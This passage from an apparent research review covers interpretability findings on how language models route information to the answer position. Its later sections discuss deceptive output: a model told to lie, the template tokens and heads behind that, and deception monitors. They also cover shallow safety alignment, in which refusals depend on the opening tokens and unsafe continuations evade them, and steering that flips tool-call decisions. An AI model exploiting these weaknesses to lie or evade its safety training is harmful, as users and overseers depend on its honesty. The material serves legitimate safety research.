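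The related words came mainly from early MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers at the subject removed about 88% of them, while switching off attention removed less than 30%. MLPs therefore assemble the facts, and attention heads usually pick out the one that answers the prompt.

Knockout has a side effect, which He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, try to avoid. Blocking a token before the softmax moves its weight to the other tokens, so the output may change because the head now reads something else more strongly. Their alternative sets the weight to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights alone. For the made-up head above, the two methods give these outputs:

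| Token removed | Blocked before the softmax | Zeroed after the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| "Australia" | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Start marker | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The methods give nearly the same result for "Australia" because most of the weight freed by blocking it goes to the marker. They give different results for the marker because blocking it before the softmax raises the weight on "Australia" from 0.15 to 0.75. A large effect from blocking a sink like the marker is therefore not evidence that the sink held information.

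### Arithmetic with two layers of reading

Mamidanna and colleagues asked how little movement between positions a model needs to do mental arithmetic. Their prompts were sums such as "42 + 20 - 15 = ", with numbers up to 100 and one token per number. They restricted Llama-3-8B, whose layers they number 0 to 31, in three stages:

1. Waiting, in layers 0 to 14. No position may hold information about the particular numbers at other positions.
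2. Reading, in layers 15 and 16. The last position may attend to every position, while each of the others may attend only to itself and the start marker.
3. Finishing, in layers 17 to 31. The last position may also attend only to itself and the start marker.

They left the start marker available throughout because blocking attention to it devastated performance.

To enforce the waiting stage, they replaced each state with an average over other prompts that have the same token at that position:

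$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P(x\mid x_t)}\big[h_{\ell,t}(x')\big].$$

For example, they averaged the state at "20" over many sums of the form "A + 20 - C". The average keeps what these prompts share, such as 20 being the second of three numbers, and removes all information about 42 and 15.

Faithfulness is the share of the problems the intact model gets right that the restricted model also gets right. For A+B+C, it was 0.995. Waiting one layer longer or reading only in layer 15 made performance collapse. The model can therefore do all the computation specific to the problem at the last position, in the upper half of the layers. It doesn't need to form the partial sum 42 + 20 at an earlier position and pass it on.

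The waiting layers still do some necessary computation. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four cruder replacements, including copying the embeddings straight to layer 15 and letting each token attend only to itself and the start marker. All four had a faithfulness of zero. Early attention evidently provides something the model needs for every sum of the same form, such as a representation of the format.

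A restricted model shows what is sufficient, but the intact model could still work differently. To check, Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position's attention to earlier tokens, except the start marker, in one layer of the intact model at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and blocking layer 16 caused one on all but two tasks. Layer 13 also mattered for problems that begin with A − B, even though the restricted model had a faithfulness of 0.995 on A − B − C without attention to earlier tokens in that layer. This may be because blocking layer 13 also removes information common to all such problems, which the restricted model gets from its averages.

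Few of the 64 heads in the two reading layers were important. Mamidanna and colleagues removed them one at a time, each time choosing the head whose loss did the least harm. Accuracy was 95.5% on A+B+C after they removed 59 heads, and 95.0% on A+B−C after they removed 56. Of the heads left for A+B+C, one in layer 16 attended to the first number, and two in layer 15 attended to the second and third. Because the removal test confirmed that these heads matter, the attention map is credible here.

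The correct answer became readable with the logit lens at the last position around layer 24. Only two heads consistently produced it in their outputs, one in layer 26 and one in layer 28. Both attended mostly to the start marker, so they would have looked idle on an attention map. Since the marker's state is the same for every problem, the answer must have come through the small attention weight on other positions. In the restricted model, the only other position these heads could read was the last one.

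As with any late rise in a logit-lens curve, the six or seven layers in between may be calculating the answer or only making it readable. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* supports the view that whatever happens there is local. It tests additions with three-digit answers in the same model, numbering the layers from 1 to 32. Setting attention outputs to zero at every position in layers 18 to 32 left at least 99.9% of answers correct, while starting at layer 17 left almost none. Layer 17 in this numbering is layer 16 in Mamidanna's, so both studies put the end of reading at the same layer. (The paper's text sometimes puts the boundary one layer lower than its table of results does.)

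The same paper edits single digits of the answer at the last position. To turn 423 into 453, it subtracts the average direction for a tens digit of 2 from the state and adds the one for 5. These edits worked well in layers 24 to 26 if the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit. Directions from sums with a different hundreds digit usually failed until a learned rotation adjusted them. By these layers, the last position holds the digits of the result in a form that the rest of the model uses.

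### Prompts that need a different route

The restricted model did well on plain sums and on sums in words, but failed almost completely on stories and code.

| Prompt given to Llama-3-8B | Accuracy of intact model | Faithfulness of restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| A − B + C | 0.296 | 0.312 |
| A + B | 0.962 | 0.854 |
| A × B | 0.937 | 0.710 |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 1.000 | 1.000 |
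| Story about two people's cookies (addition) | 0.998 | 0.005 |
| Python program that prints a + b | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The low score on A − B + C means little, because the intact model usually gets these problems wrong. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.7% of the time, and its restricted version had a faithfulness of 0.967.

Mamidanna and colleagues attribute the failures on stories and code to missing components for understanding language and programs. But the averages should still contain some of that understanding. If the experimenters averaged within each story, as they did within each type of sum, then every prompt in the average required addition. Alternatively, the numbers may reach the last position indirectly. In a story, "42" might first pass to "cookies" or the full stop after it, and the last position might then try to read it from there, after the averaging has erased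 it. Letting the last position read in all layers from 15 upwards would help separate the explanations. If the model still failed, the waiting stage would probably have removed something the model needs.

The pattern was also weaker in two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Both had to start reading earlier and keep reading for longer, and neither showed a sharp boundary. With nine waiting layers and seven or eight reading layers, they kept only 62% and 65% of their correct additions. Both got fewer than 60% of additions right to begin with. The method would need to be modified for models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into separate digits.

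### Template tokens and prompted lies

Information can also pass through an intermediate position before it reaches the last one. Huan and colleagues found that this happened at the chat template's tokens when they told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about simple facts. They disabled parts of the model on 200 prompts and had a language model score how convincing the resulting lies were.

Within roughly the first 15 layers, switching off MLPs at the template tokens, five layers at a time, sharply reduced lying, and the model often told the truth instead. Knockout showed that these tokens drew on the subject of the question, such as "Australia", around layer 10, and on words expressing the intent, such as "lie" or "deceive", around layers 11 and 12. Removing attention output at the last position did the most damage around layer 13. Huan and colleagues conclude that the template tokens combine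 the subject with the intent to lie, and that the last position then collects the result.

The final step is less certain than the others because the Llama experiment removed everything that attention brought to the last position, including information directly from the question. A repeat on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct blocked only the last position's attention to the template tokens, which tests that route better. The overall pattern was similar, but the layers involved in lying came later, at about 13 to 23.

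When the model answered honestly, however, disabling MLPs or attention at the template tokens had little effect. The logit lens still showed possible answers at those tokens in both conditions, whether or not the model was using them to answer.

Huan and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses template tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But lying also requires the model to combine the question with an extra instruction, while answering honestly requires only the question. Asking for the country's currency instead of its capital, with the request in a separate sentence, would be a useful control. If disabling the template tokens disrupted that answer too, the model would be using them to combine instructions in general. Kumaran and colleagues' work on stated confidence already suggests that template tokens can relay other kinds of information.

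Lying also depended on few heads. Huan and colleagues removed heads from Llama one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal reduced lying most. They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when answering honestly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. After they removed 12 of the 1,024 heads, the error rate when the model was told to lie fell to the level of ordinary mistakes. Removing heads also affected longer answers. When asked for an untruthful answer about Jeff Bezos, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans, but without its 20 most important lying heads it described the founder of Amazon. The model was explicitly asked to lie in all these tests, so the same heads may not matter for lies that a model tells unprompted, which are the ones a deception monitor most needs to catch.

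Other models may gather information at other tokens, or at no particular token. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on logic puzzles and found that full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, while the question mark was both necessary and sufficient in layers 7 to 11. They suggest that information passes from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7. The late-layer result may be partly due to the question mark's position at or near the end of the prompt. In DeepSeek, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient only in the first of 24 layers.

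### Removing late attention altogether

If the answer-start position has gathered the information it needs from earlier tokens by the middle layers, attention in the upper layers should be unnecessary. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this on four 32-layer models by changing the states of all tokens before the current one in several ways. Freezing copies the earlier tokens' states at a chosen layer into all the layers above it, so those tokens get no further processing. Noise replaces their states with random vectors. A more drastic test skips attention entirely from a chosen layer upwards.

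On questions about capital cities, all three general models kept their accuracy when the experimenters froze roughly the top half of the layers or added noise in the top 30%. Replacing the state at "Italy" with the one at "France" changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris", but only when the swap was made below the top third of the layers.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports a similar cut-off for a trigger phrase that makes a model change language. Removing the trigger's cached keys and values had the largest effect at layers 0 and 17 of 32, while removing them only in late layers had no effect.

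Results were less consistent on SQuAD, a reading task where the answer is a stretch of text from a given passage. Llama2-7B tolerated freezing from layer 18 onward and having its attention skipped from layer 27 onward. Mistral-7B matched its normal score only when freezing started at layer 30. Yi-6B tolerated freezing from layer 25 onward but never fully tolerated noise.

The noise results may overstate how much the models still depend on information from earlier positions. Putting random vectors at every earlier position also destroys the attention sink, so heads that would otherwise have added almost nothing may add noise to the residual stream. Skipping attention avoids this problem because removing the small output of those heads changes little.

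Even on similar sums, models differ in how late their attention takes information from the numbers. In Llama-3-8B, this finishes at mid-depth. In Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, skipping late attention reduced accuracy on single-digit sums to chance at every starting layer that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tried, but freezing from layer 16 did no harm. Together, these results suggest that attention in Llemma's upper layers still takes information from the numbers, but that the positions holding them need no further processing. The timing therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

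Removing attention parts permanently also costs less than removing MLPs. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites figures for two models whose scores average several tasks:

| Model | Intact | 8 attention parts removed | 8 MLP parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.534 |
| Llama | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.619 |

The paper removes the attention parts whose output is most similar to their input, which are mostly in later layers. Attention sinks partly explain this. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that use the start marker as a "dumping ground" for spare attention, and reports that many of them, mainly in higher layers, can be removed with little loss of performance. As with the removal of whole layers, average scores can hide damage on particular tasks.

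*ShishuLM* (2025) trained small models from scratch without attention in their top layers. This alone made them worse, but adding enough MLPs to restore the original size made up for it. Models that kept two-thirds of their attention layers matched or slightly beat the originals, while those that kept less than about half did clearly worse. The upper layers seem to benefit from extra computation, but much of it can happen within one position.

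Models that process images show a similar division. *Streamline Without Sacrifice* (2025) blocked attention from image tokens to one another. Models built on Vicuna 1.5 kept their full performance when the block began in the middle layers, but one built on Qwen2-7B did so only when the block was limited to the last quarter of the layers.

### Names that a model copies late

The clearest exception to mid-depth reading comes from He and colleagues, who studied how a model repeats a name from its prompt. They tested Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, on prompts such as "The name printed on the badge is Orwell", followed by a question asking for the name. They used 100 names in five such templates.

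Their version of knockout removed attention to the name in eight neighbouring layers at a time. This did almost no harm in the first half of the model and the most harm just past the midpoint and again near the end. Around layer 24, it mattered little in four of the five templates. They then ran the opposite test, allowing the last position to read the name only within a chosen window of layers. The model never produced the right name with windows in the first half, but came close to full recovery with the best 12-layer windows in the second half. Qwen3-8B therefore reads the name in two groups of late layers, one of which is in the part of the model where other studies find attention dispensable.

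The late reading also depended on earlier attention between other tokens. When the other words in the prompt were blocked from attending to the name, nearly half of the model's outputs were different names for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two templates, the model often failed to name the right person. In those two, the last position attended much less to the name in late layers, and restoring that attention recovered the right person in almost every case. Letting the other words attend to the name only in layers 5 and 6 improved exact copying considerably.

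Those words generally did not store the name. When the last position could attend to them but not to the name, the model almost never answered correctly. Adding a true description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" helped somewhat, but "a human" or a false description hardly helped. Early attention in this task mainly influences which positions the late layers attend to, so blocking it can change the answer even though it carries little of the answer's content.

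Copying may also explain the uneven SQuAD results, since the model has to reproduce exact words from a passage. It could identify the right person or place by the middle layers and still need to attend to the passage later to copy the wording. One could test this by asking the same question in two forms, one answered with a word from the passage and the other with yes or no, and comparing the layer after which attention is no longer needed.

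### How long the gathering lasts

The studies agree that the answer-start position does most of its reading after the early layers, but the end point varies.

| What the last position needs | Model | Main layers where it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a plain sum | Llama-3-8B | 15 and 16 of 0–31 |
| Material for a prompted lie | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About 13 of 32 |
| Relation and subject of a fact | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | Middle to upper, relation first |
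| Numbers in a single-digit sum | Llemma-7B | Still reading in the upper layers |
| A name to copy | Qwen3-8B-Base | Just past the midpoint, and near the end |

For plain sums in Llama-3-8B, the last position reads from earlier tokens only briefly, and the remaining 15 layers compute almost entirely within that position. When a model is prompted to lie, a similar burst of reading occurs at mid-depth, after some of the information has been combined at the template tokens. This agrees with the patching results, where patching the last position often starts to change the answer around the middle layers. The causal weight of that position in late layers can therefore come from information that arrived many layers earlier.

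Most of these measurements cover the prediction of a single token. In a longer answer, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra," the model may not gather the information for "Canberra" until it reaches "is".

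## How the first answer tokens shape the rest of the response

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, study the commitment step, $t_c$, at which a model gives its answer. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra." this is the sixth token. The prompt largely determines when the step comes. Instruction-tuned models usually give a short answer straight away, so $t_c = 1$, but they commit later when the prompt requests a complete sentence. Base models, which have not had instruction tuning, tend to write some filler first.

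Entropy, the standard measure of a model's uncertainty, doesn't reliably locate the commitment step. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, average entropy was highest at the commitment step, but the commitment step had the highest entropy in only 20% of individual answers. Entropy can also be high whether the model is undecided between two answers or between two spellings of one answer.

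Yeom and colleagues therefore add up the probability of every token that could begin a given answer $c$, and call the total its semantic probability mass:

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c)=\sum_{v\in S_c}P(v\mid Q,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far, and $S_c$ contains the first token of each accepted way of writing the answer. Calculating this quantity for the right answer requires knowing that answer, so it can be used for analysis but not as a detector.

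In the full-sentence answers, the right answer's mass was close to zero except at the commitment step, where it averaged 0.92 when the model was correct and 0.77 when it was wrong. The mass predicted correctness best at that step. Its predictions were no better than chance two or more steps earlier, and they faded back to chance within a few steps afterward.

Grammar accounts for part of this sharp peak, because "Canberra" is an unlikely next word after "The capital" even if the model can answer the question correctly. The result shows that next-token probabilities indicate correctness at only a few token positions, but the hidden states at other positions may still contain information about it.

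### Errors made with the right answer in reach

A model can give most of its probability to the right answer and still answer incorrectly, as happens with a question about Saint Basil's Cathedral. The table lists the probabilities for the first answer token.

| First token | Probability | Begins the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "Saint" | 0.244 | Yes |
| "C" | 0.131 | Yes |
| "St" | 0.115 | Yes |
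| Other accepted forms | 0.011 | Yes |
| "Mos" | 0.312 | No |
| All other tokens | 0.187 | No |

The right answer has a total probability of 0.501, almost all of it split over three spellings. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, picks "Mos". Sampling in proportion to these probabilities would begin the right answer about half the time.

Yeom and colleagues looked for similar cases in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, using 3,000 short factual questions per model. They counted a wrong answer as a "commitment failure" if the right answer had a probability mass of at least 0.2 at the first token. These failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. Their number also grew, from 401 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 780 in the 70-billion one, so the rise in their share isn't just a result of larger models making fewer other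 errors.

However, in about 80% of these failures the model's first token was correct and the error came later, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Many names begin with "Adam", so a high probability for that token is weak evidence that the model favored "Adam Smith" as the full answer. In such cases the second token determines the answer, although the analysis places the commitment at the first. The clearer cases, in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2 but produced a first token that could not begin it, make up only 3% to 10% of all errors.

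Some of these clearer cases occur because the right answer's probability is split among several spellings, mainly in small models and base models. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, about 99% of the right answer's probability was on a single token, but the wrong token was on average 1.45 times as probable as all the right ones together. Adding up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing would correct the Saint Basil's error, but it wouldn't help in a typical failure of this kind.

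Instruction tuning seems to increase the probability a model assigns to the wrong token when it makes the wrong choice. In the clearer cases, that token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of similar sizes.

### Supplying the right first token

If a model has the answer but starts on the wrong token, giving it the right first token should help it answer correctly. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* with 16 instruction-tuned models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They placed the first token of the correct answer at the start of the response and let the model continue with greedy decoding. The main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, because the first token of a one-token answer is the whole answer.

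On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected 40% to 50% of each model's errors, except in the three least accurate models, where the share was lower, down to a fifth. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the corrected errors needed only the first token. A random token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama-3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference.

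Some of the gain comes from the information in the cue. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that it starts with "P". The gains in Russian were among the smallest of the seven languages tested, probably because the first token in Russian is often a single letter, which narrows the answer less.

To test for knowledge beyond this hint, Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities. They gave the model each question once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. The model had originally given the two tokens similar probabilities, and the right one was not among its likely openings. Four models continued the right token more confidently than the partner's on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected if the token were only a hint.

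The models therefore had some knowledge of answers they hadn't produced, but the margin is modest, and some of the corrected errors are probably lucky guesses. Sampled reasoning gives further evidence of this knowledge. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning 16 times per question, at least one attempt was right on 77% of the questions where the cue had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had originally got wrong.

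This knowledge is hard to use without already knowing the correct answer, because the cue comes from that answer. Having Llama-3.1-8B continue from each of 36 possible first characters and score the continuations itself helped little, because it usually continued its own wrong first character more confidently than the right one.

### Openers that change the length but not the answer

The first token of a worked solution can have a large effect on the text that follows, even though it is usually a word such as "Okay" or "First" that has no bearing on the answer. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. All three were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On school maths problems, their reasoning ran much longer when it began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". Forcing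 the models to start with a particular one of these words produced the same difference.

The first token might affect the length of the reasoning only indirectly, by changing the next few sentences. To test this, Liu and colleagues took the first 200 tokens of a piece of reasoning, replaced the first token, kept the other 199 and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the model generated after those 200.

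| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Replaced by "To" | Replaced by "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

Accuracy fell by only 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. The reverse replacement lengthened the reasoning. In the smallest model, the remaining tokens rose from 48 to about 500, but in Distill-Qwen-7B they rose only from 43 to at most 75. On programming problems, replacing a "long" opener shortened the rest by just 5% to 13%.

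The other 199 tokens were identical, so the opener could only have affected the point where the model resumed through cached states, either at the opener's own position or at later ones. To trace this influence, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions at every position when the response began with "First" and when it began with "Okay". The 10% of positions with the largest differences accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference.

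They then blocked attention to the opener from positions where the difference exceeded a threshold. This narrowed the gap in length between the two openers by 51% to 96%, though it affected less than a quarter of positions. Blocking attention from every third position narrowed the gap less, so the shift in attention weight from blocking is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Much of the opener's effect therefore seems to depend on direct attention to it from a few sensitive positions, at least in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

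Kim and No found that the first token had little effect on whether the answer was right. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most probable first token had an average probability of 0.653 on school maths problems, about 50,000 times that of the twentieth most probable. When they forced the model to start with the most probable token, accuracy was 87.69%, compared with 85.41% for the twentieth. Different first tokens led to different solutions, even when Kim and No excluded those tokens from the comparison.

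Kim and No used this to improve a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training favours the attempts that did better than the group average. The model learns little when the attempts in a group are all alike, so they pick four first tokens at random from the twenty most probable and divide the attempts equally among them. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths.

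| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 84.53 |
| Standard, with no direct update to the first token | 84.61 |
| Varied second token | 85.29 |
| Varied token at the most uncertain early position | 85.37 |
| Varied first token | 86.28 |

Varying the opener worked best, while leaving the first token out of the training update achieved almost nothing, so the gain seems to come from the model trying a wider range of solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four harder sets of maths problems rose from 37.58% to 43.82%. Much of that rise comes from small competition sets, where a gain of 6.67 points is two problems out of 30. On the 500-problem set, the gain was 1.6 points.

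### Safety training and the first few tokens

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the refusals tend to open in the same way. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, according to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. To find out which predictions the training had changed, they ran the safety-trained model and its base model over the same harmful answers, written by a third model. At each token $k$ they computed the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

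$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

Such a narrow change can be effective because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training lowers the chance of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if no later token's probability changes. In addition, base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun. When Qi and colleagues started base Llama-2's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful outputs fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For base Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

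They attribute the pattern to missing training examples. People who write refusals for fine-tuning don't first write half of a harmful answer, so the model never trains on switching from a harmful answer to a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an additional explanation based on the strength of the training signal at each token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on a target token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes it less.

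Their proof assumes that $p$ gets close to 1. In their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5, where the training signal is still half its maximum. Their argument therefore predicts a weaker but not negligible signal at later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes instead that early tokens receive more of the training signal because they influence every later prediction. That would apply to any fine-tuning, so it doesn't explain why safety training in particular should be shallow.

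Qi and colleagues tested a remedy, and the results support their explanation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples that included the missing kind of text, refusals that come after an unsafe answer has begun. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of an unsafe answer. This training considerably raised the divergence at later tokens. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

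Such training may only move the limit further into the response. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that models with this training returned to refusing less often as the unsafe text grew longer, with a refusal rate of about 40% after 500 tokens. But however deep into the response the researchers inserted the template's "assistant" marker, probes could detect the harm from the models' hidden states at that marker. The models often didn't use this information when choosing the next token.

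Studies of other training methods report changes later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. If these are natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline substantially affected tokens beyond the opening.

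*SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and low divergence on general ones. Divergence measures how much training changed the predictions, but not whether each change made the response safer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately concentrates the change. Its model writes a short assessment, then a decision token that controls the rest of the response. The effect of training peaks around that token.

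The refusal signal inside a model can also change when the model starts generating a response. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracks this signal in reasoning models and links unsafe behaviour on harmful prompts to a drop in the signal around the first generated token. The drop also appeared on harmless prompts in R1-8B, but not clearly in R1-7B, so part of it may reflect the switch from processing the prompt to generating a response.

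All the divergence measurements compare outputs, so they can't show that safety training left the rest of the model unchanged. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against concluding that training affects only style or that safety is just an added filter.

### A cause, or the first sign of a plan?

The replacement experiments show that a first token can change the rest of the response. Sok, Liu and their colleagues changed the token but left the prompt and its cached states as they were, so the difference in the response must have come from the token and not from a plan that the model formed while reading the prompt. The experiments don't show how much of a normal response the model has already determined before it produces the first token.

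Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* that much about a response is already settled before the model writes its first token. They trained small neural-network probes on the internal states that produce that token. The probes did better than chance at predicting the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, which option the model would choose after an explanation, and whether its answer would be correct. This held for both chat and base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on datasets the probes had not seen in training.

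Dong and colleagues count any such success as evidence of planning, which is a low bar. They used greedy decoding, so each prompt always led to the same response, and any property of the response was in principle predictable from the prompt. A probe could predict a long solution just by detecting a hard problem. One check would be to train a probe to predict the first model's responses from a different model's states on the same prompts. If it did equally well, the original result would be weak evidence that the first model plans. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

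*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that a choice can also arise from sampling alone. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, all of a model's runs had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another lacked. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. Once a sampled option was in the text, the model's later answers matched it about 99% of the time.

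Nothing in this test strongly favoured one option. For a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", the state before the first token can make one answer so likely that sampling rarely changes it. The same state can almost completely determine some features of a response while leaving others to depend on sampling.

This explains how Dong and Shkolnikov can both be right. Response length $L$ varies between prompts $x$, and also between runs of the same prompt:

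$$\mathrm{Var}(L)=\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[L\mid x]\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(L\mid x)\big].$$

A probe that reads the prompt's states can predict only differences between prompts, because those states are the same every time a prompt is run. Dong's experiment used greedy decoding, which removes the variation between runs, so it could not detect any effect of sampling. The secret-choice test compared runs with identical text, so all the variation it found came from sampling.

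Suppose an easy problem takes 200 tokens if the model opens with "To" and 400 if it opens with "Okay", while a hard problem takes 800 and 1,000 respectively. If both problems and both openers are equally common, the variance in length is 90,000 between prompts and 10,000 between runs of the same prompt. A perfect probe could therefore account for 90% of the variation in length before the model wrote anything, yet opening with "Okay" instead of "To" would still double the length of the easy solution.

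Sok and colleagues' paired questions provide some evidence that a model's original answer can survive a change of first token. When the team gave the models a wrong first token, the answer changed on 63% to 89% of questions, depending on the model, and stayed the same on the rest. The test used questions where the right first token was not among the model's likely openings, so the figures may differ for facts it knows well. Researchers could measure the first token's influence in ordinary use by sampling many responses to each prompt and calculating how much of the variation between runs depends on that token.

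## When the answer follows written reasoning

Most strong models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens. The first tokens they generate belong to the reasoning, and the final answer may start long after its content is fixed. When a model answers directly, the end of the prompt is also the position just before the answer, but written reasoning separates the two.

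Suppose a reasoning model receives the Australia question. It writes "Sydney is larger, but the capital is Canberra" between the markers that open and close its reasoning. It then answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

| Position | Token held there | Token its final state predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Opening marker | "Sydney" |
| Within the reasoning | For example, the second "is" | "Canberra" |
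| End of the reasoning, now the answer-start position | Closing marker | "The" |
| First answer token | "The" | "capital" |

Some templates add line breaks around the markers, which moves these positions by a token or two.

By the closing marker, "Canberra" is already in the text, and the model can answer by copying it. Swapping the state there may still change the answer, but would reveal little about where the model retrieved the city's name. A probe at the opening marker, like any probe on the prompt alone, misses whatever sampling adds during the reasoning.

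### A choice that is readable before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested whether a model's decision to call a tool, such as a weather service, could be predicted from its internal state before it starts reasoning. They trained linear probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and tested them on two benchmarks. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC was lower when the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, but was close to 1 again by the end.

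The early probe agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. With only two outcomes, guessing would often agree too. The prompts also differ in ways that make the outcome easy to predict. One benchmark, BFCL, mixes simple requests that a tool can handle with requests that fit none of the available tools. A probe could do well by detecting that mismatch, even if the model's response was not yet determined. A harder test would run each prompt many times and check whether the probe's score predicts how often the model calls the tool.

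As a causal test, Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the average pre-reasoning state for "no tool" prompts from the average for "tool" prompts. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model ran on 100 new prompts per condition. The table shows how often the largest multiple reversed the model's choice.

| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
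|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Pushing along an unrelated direction reversed no choices, so the effect is specific to the direction used. But the experimenters kept pushing while the model generated its reasoning, so the reversals don't show that the state before the reasoning fixes the choice. With reasoning switched off, the same push reversed only 18–29% of Qwen's choices, which suggests that much of the effect builds up during the reasoning. Pushing only at the opening marker would separate the effect of changing the state before the reasoning from the effect of pushing during it.

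The reasoning often justified the new choice. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally wrote that it couldn't play music. Under the push, it wrote about the same problem and then set the volume to 100.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole of the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions and tried to predict the model's final letter from partial reasoning in three ways:

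1. An attention probe pools the hidden states of all the tokens so far, giving some more weight than others.
2. Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose a letter at once.
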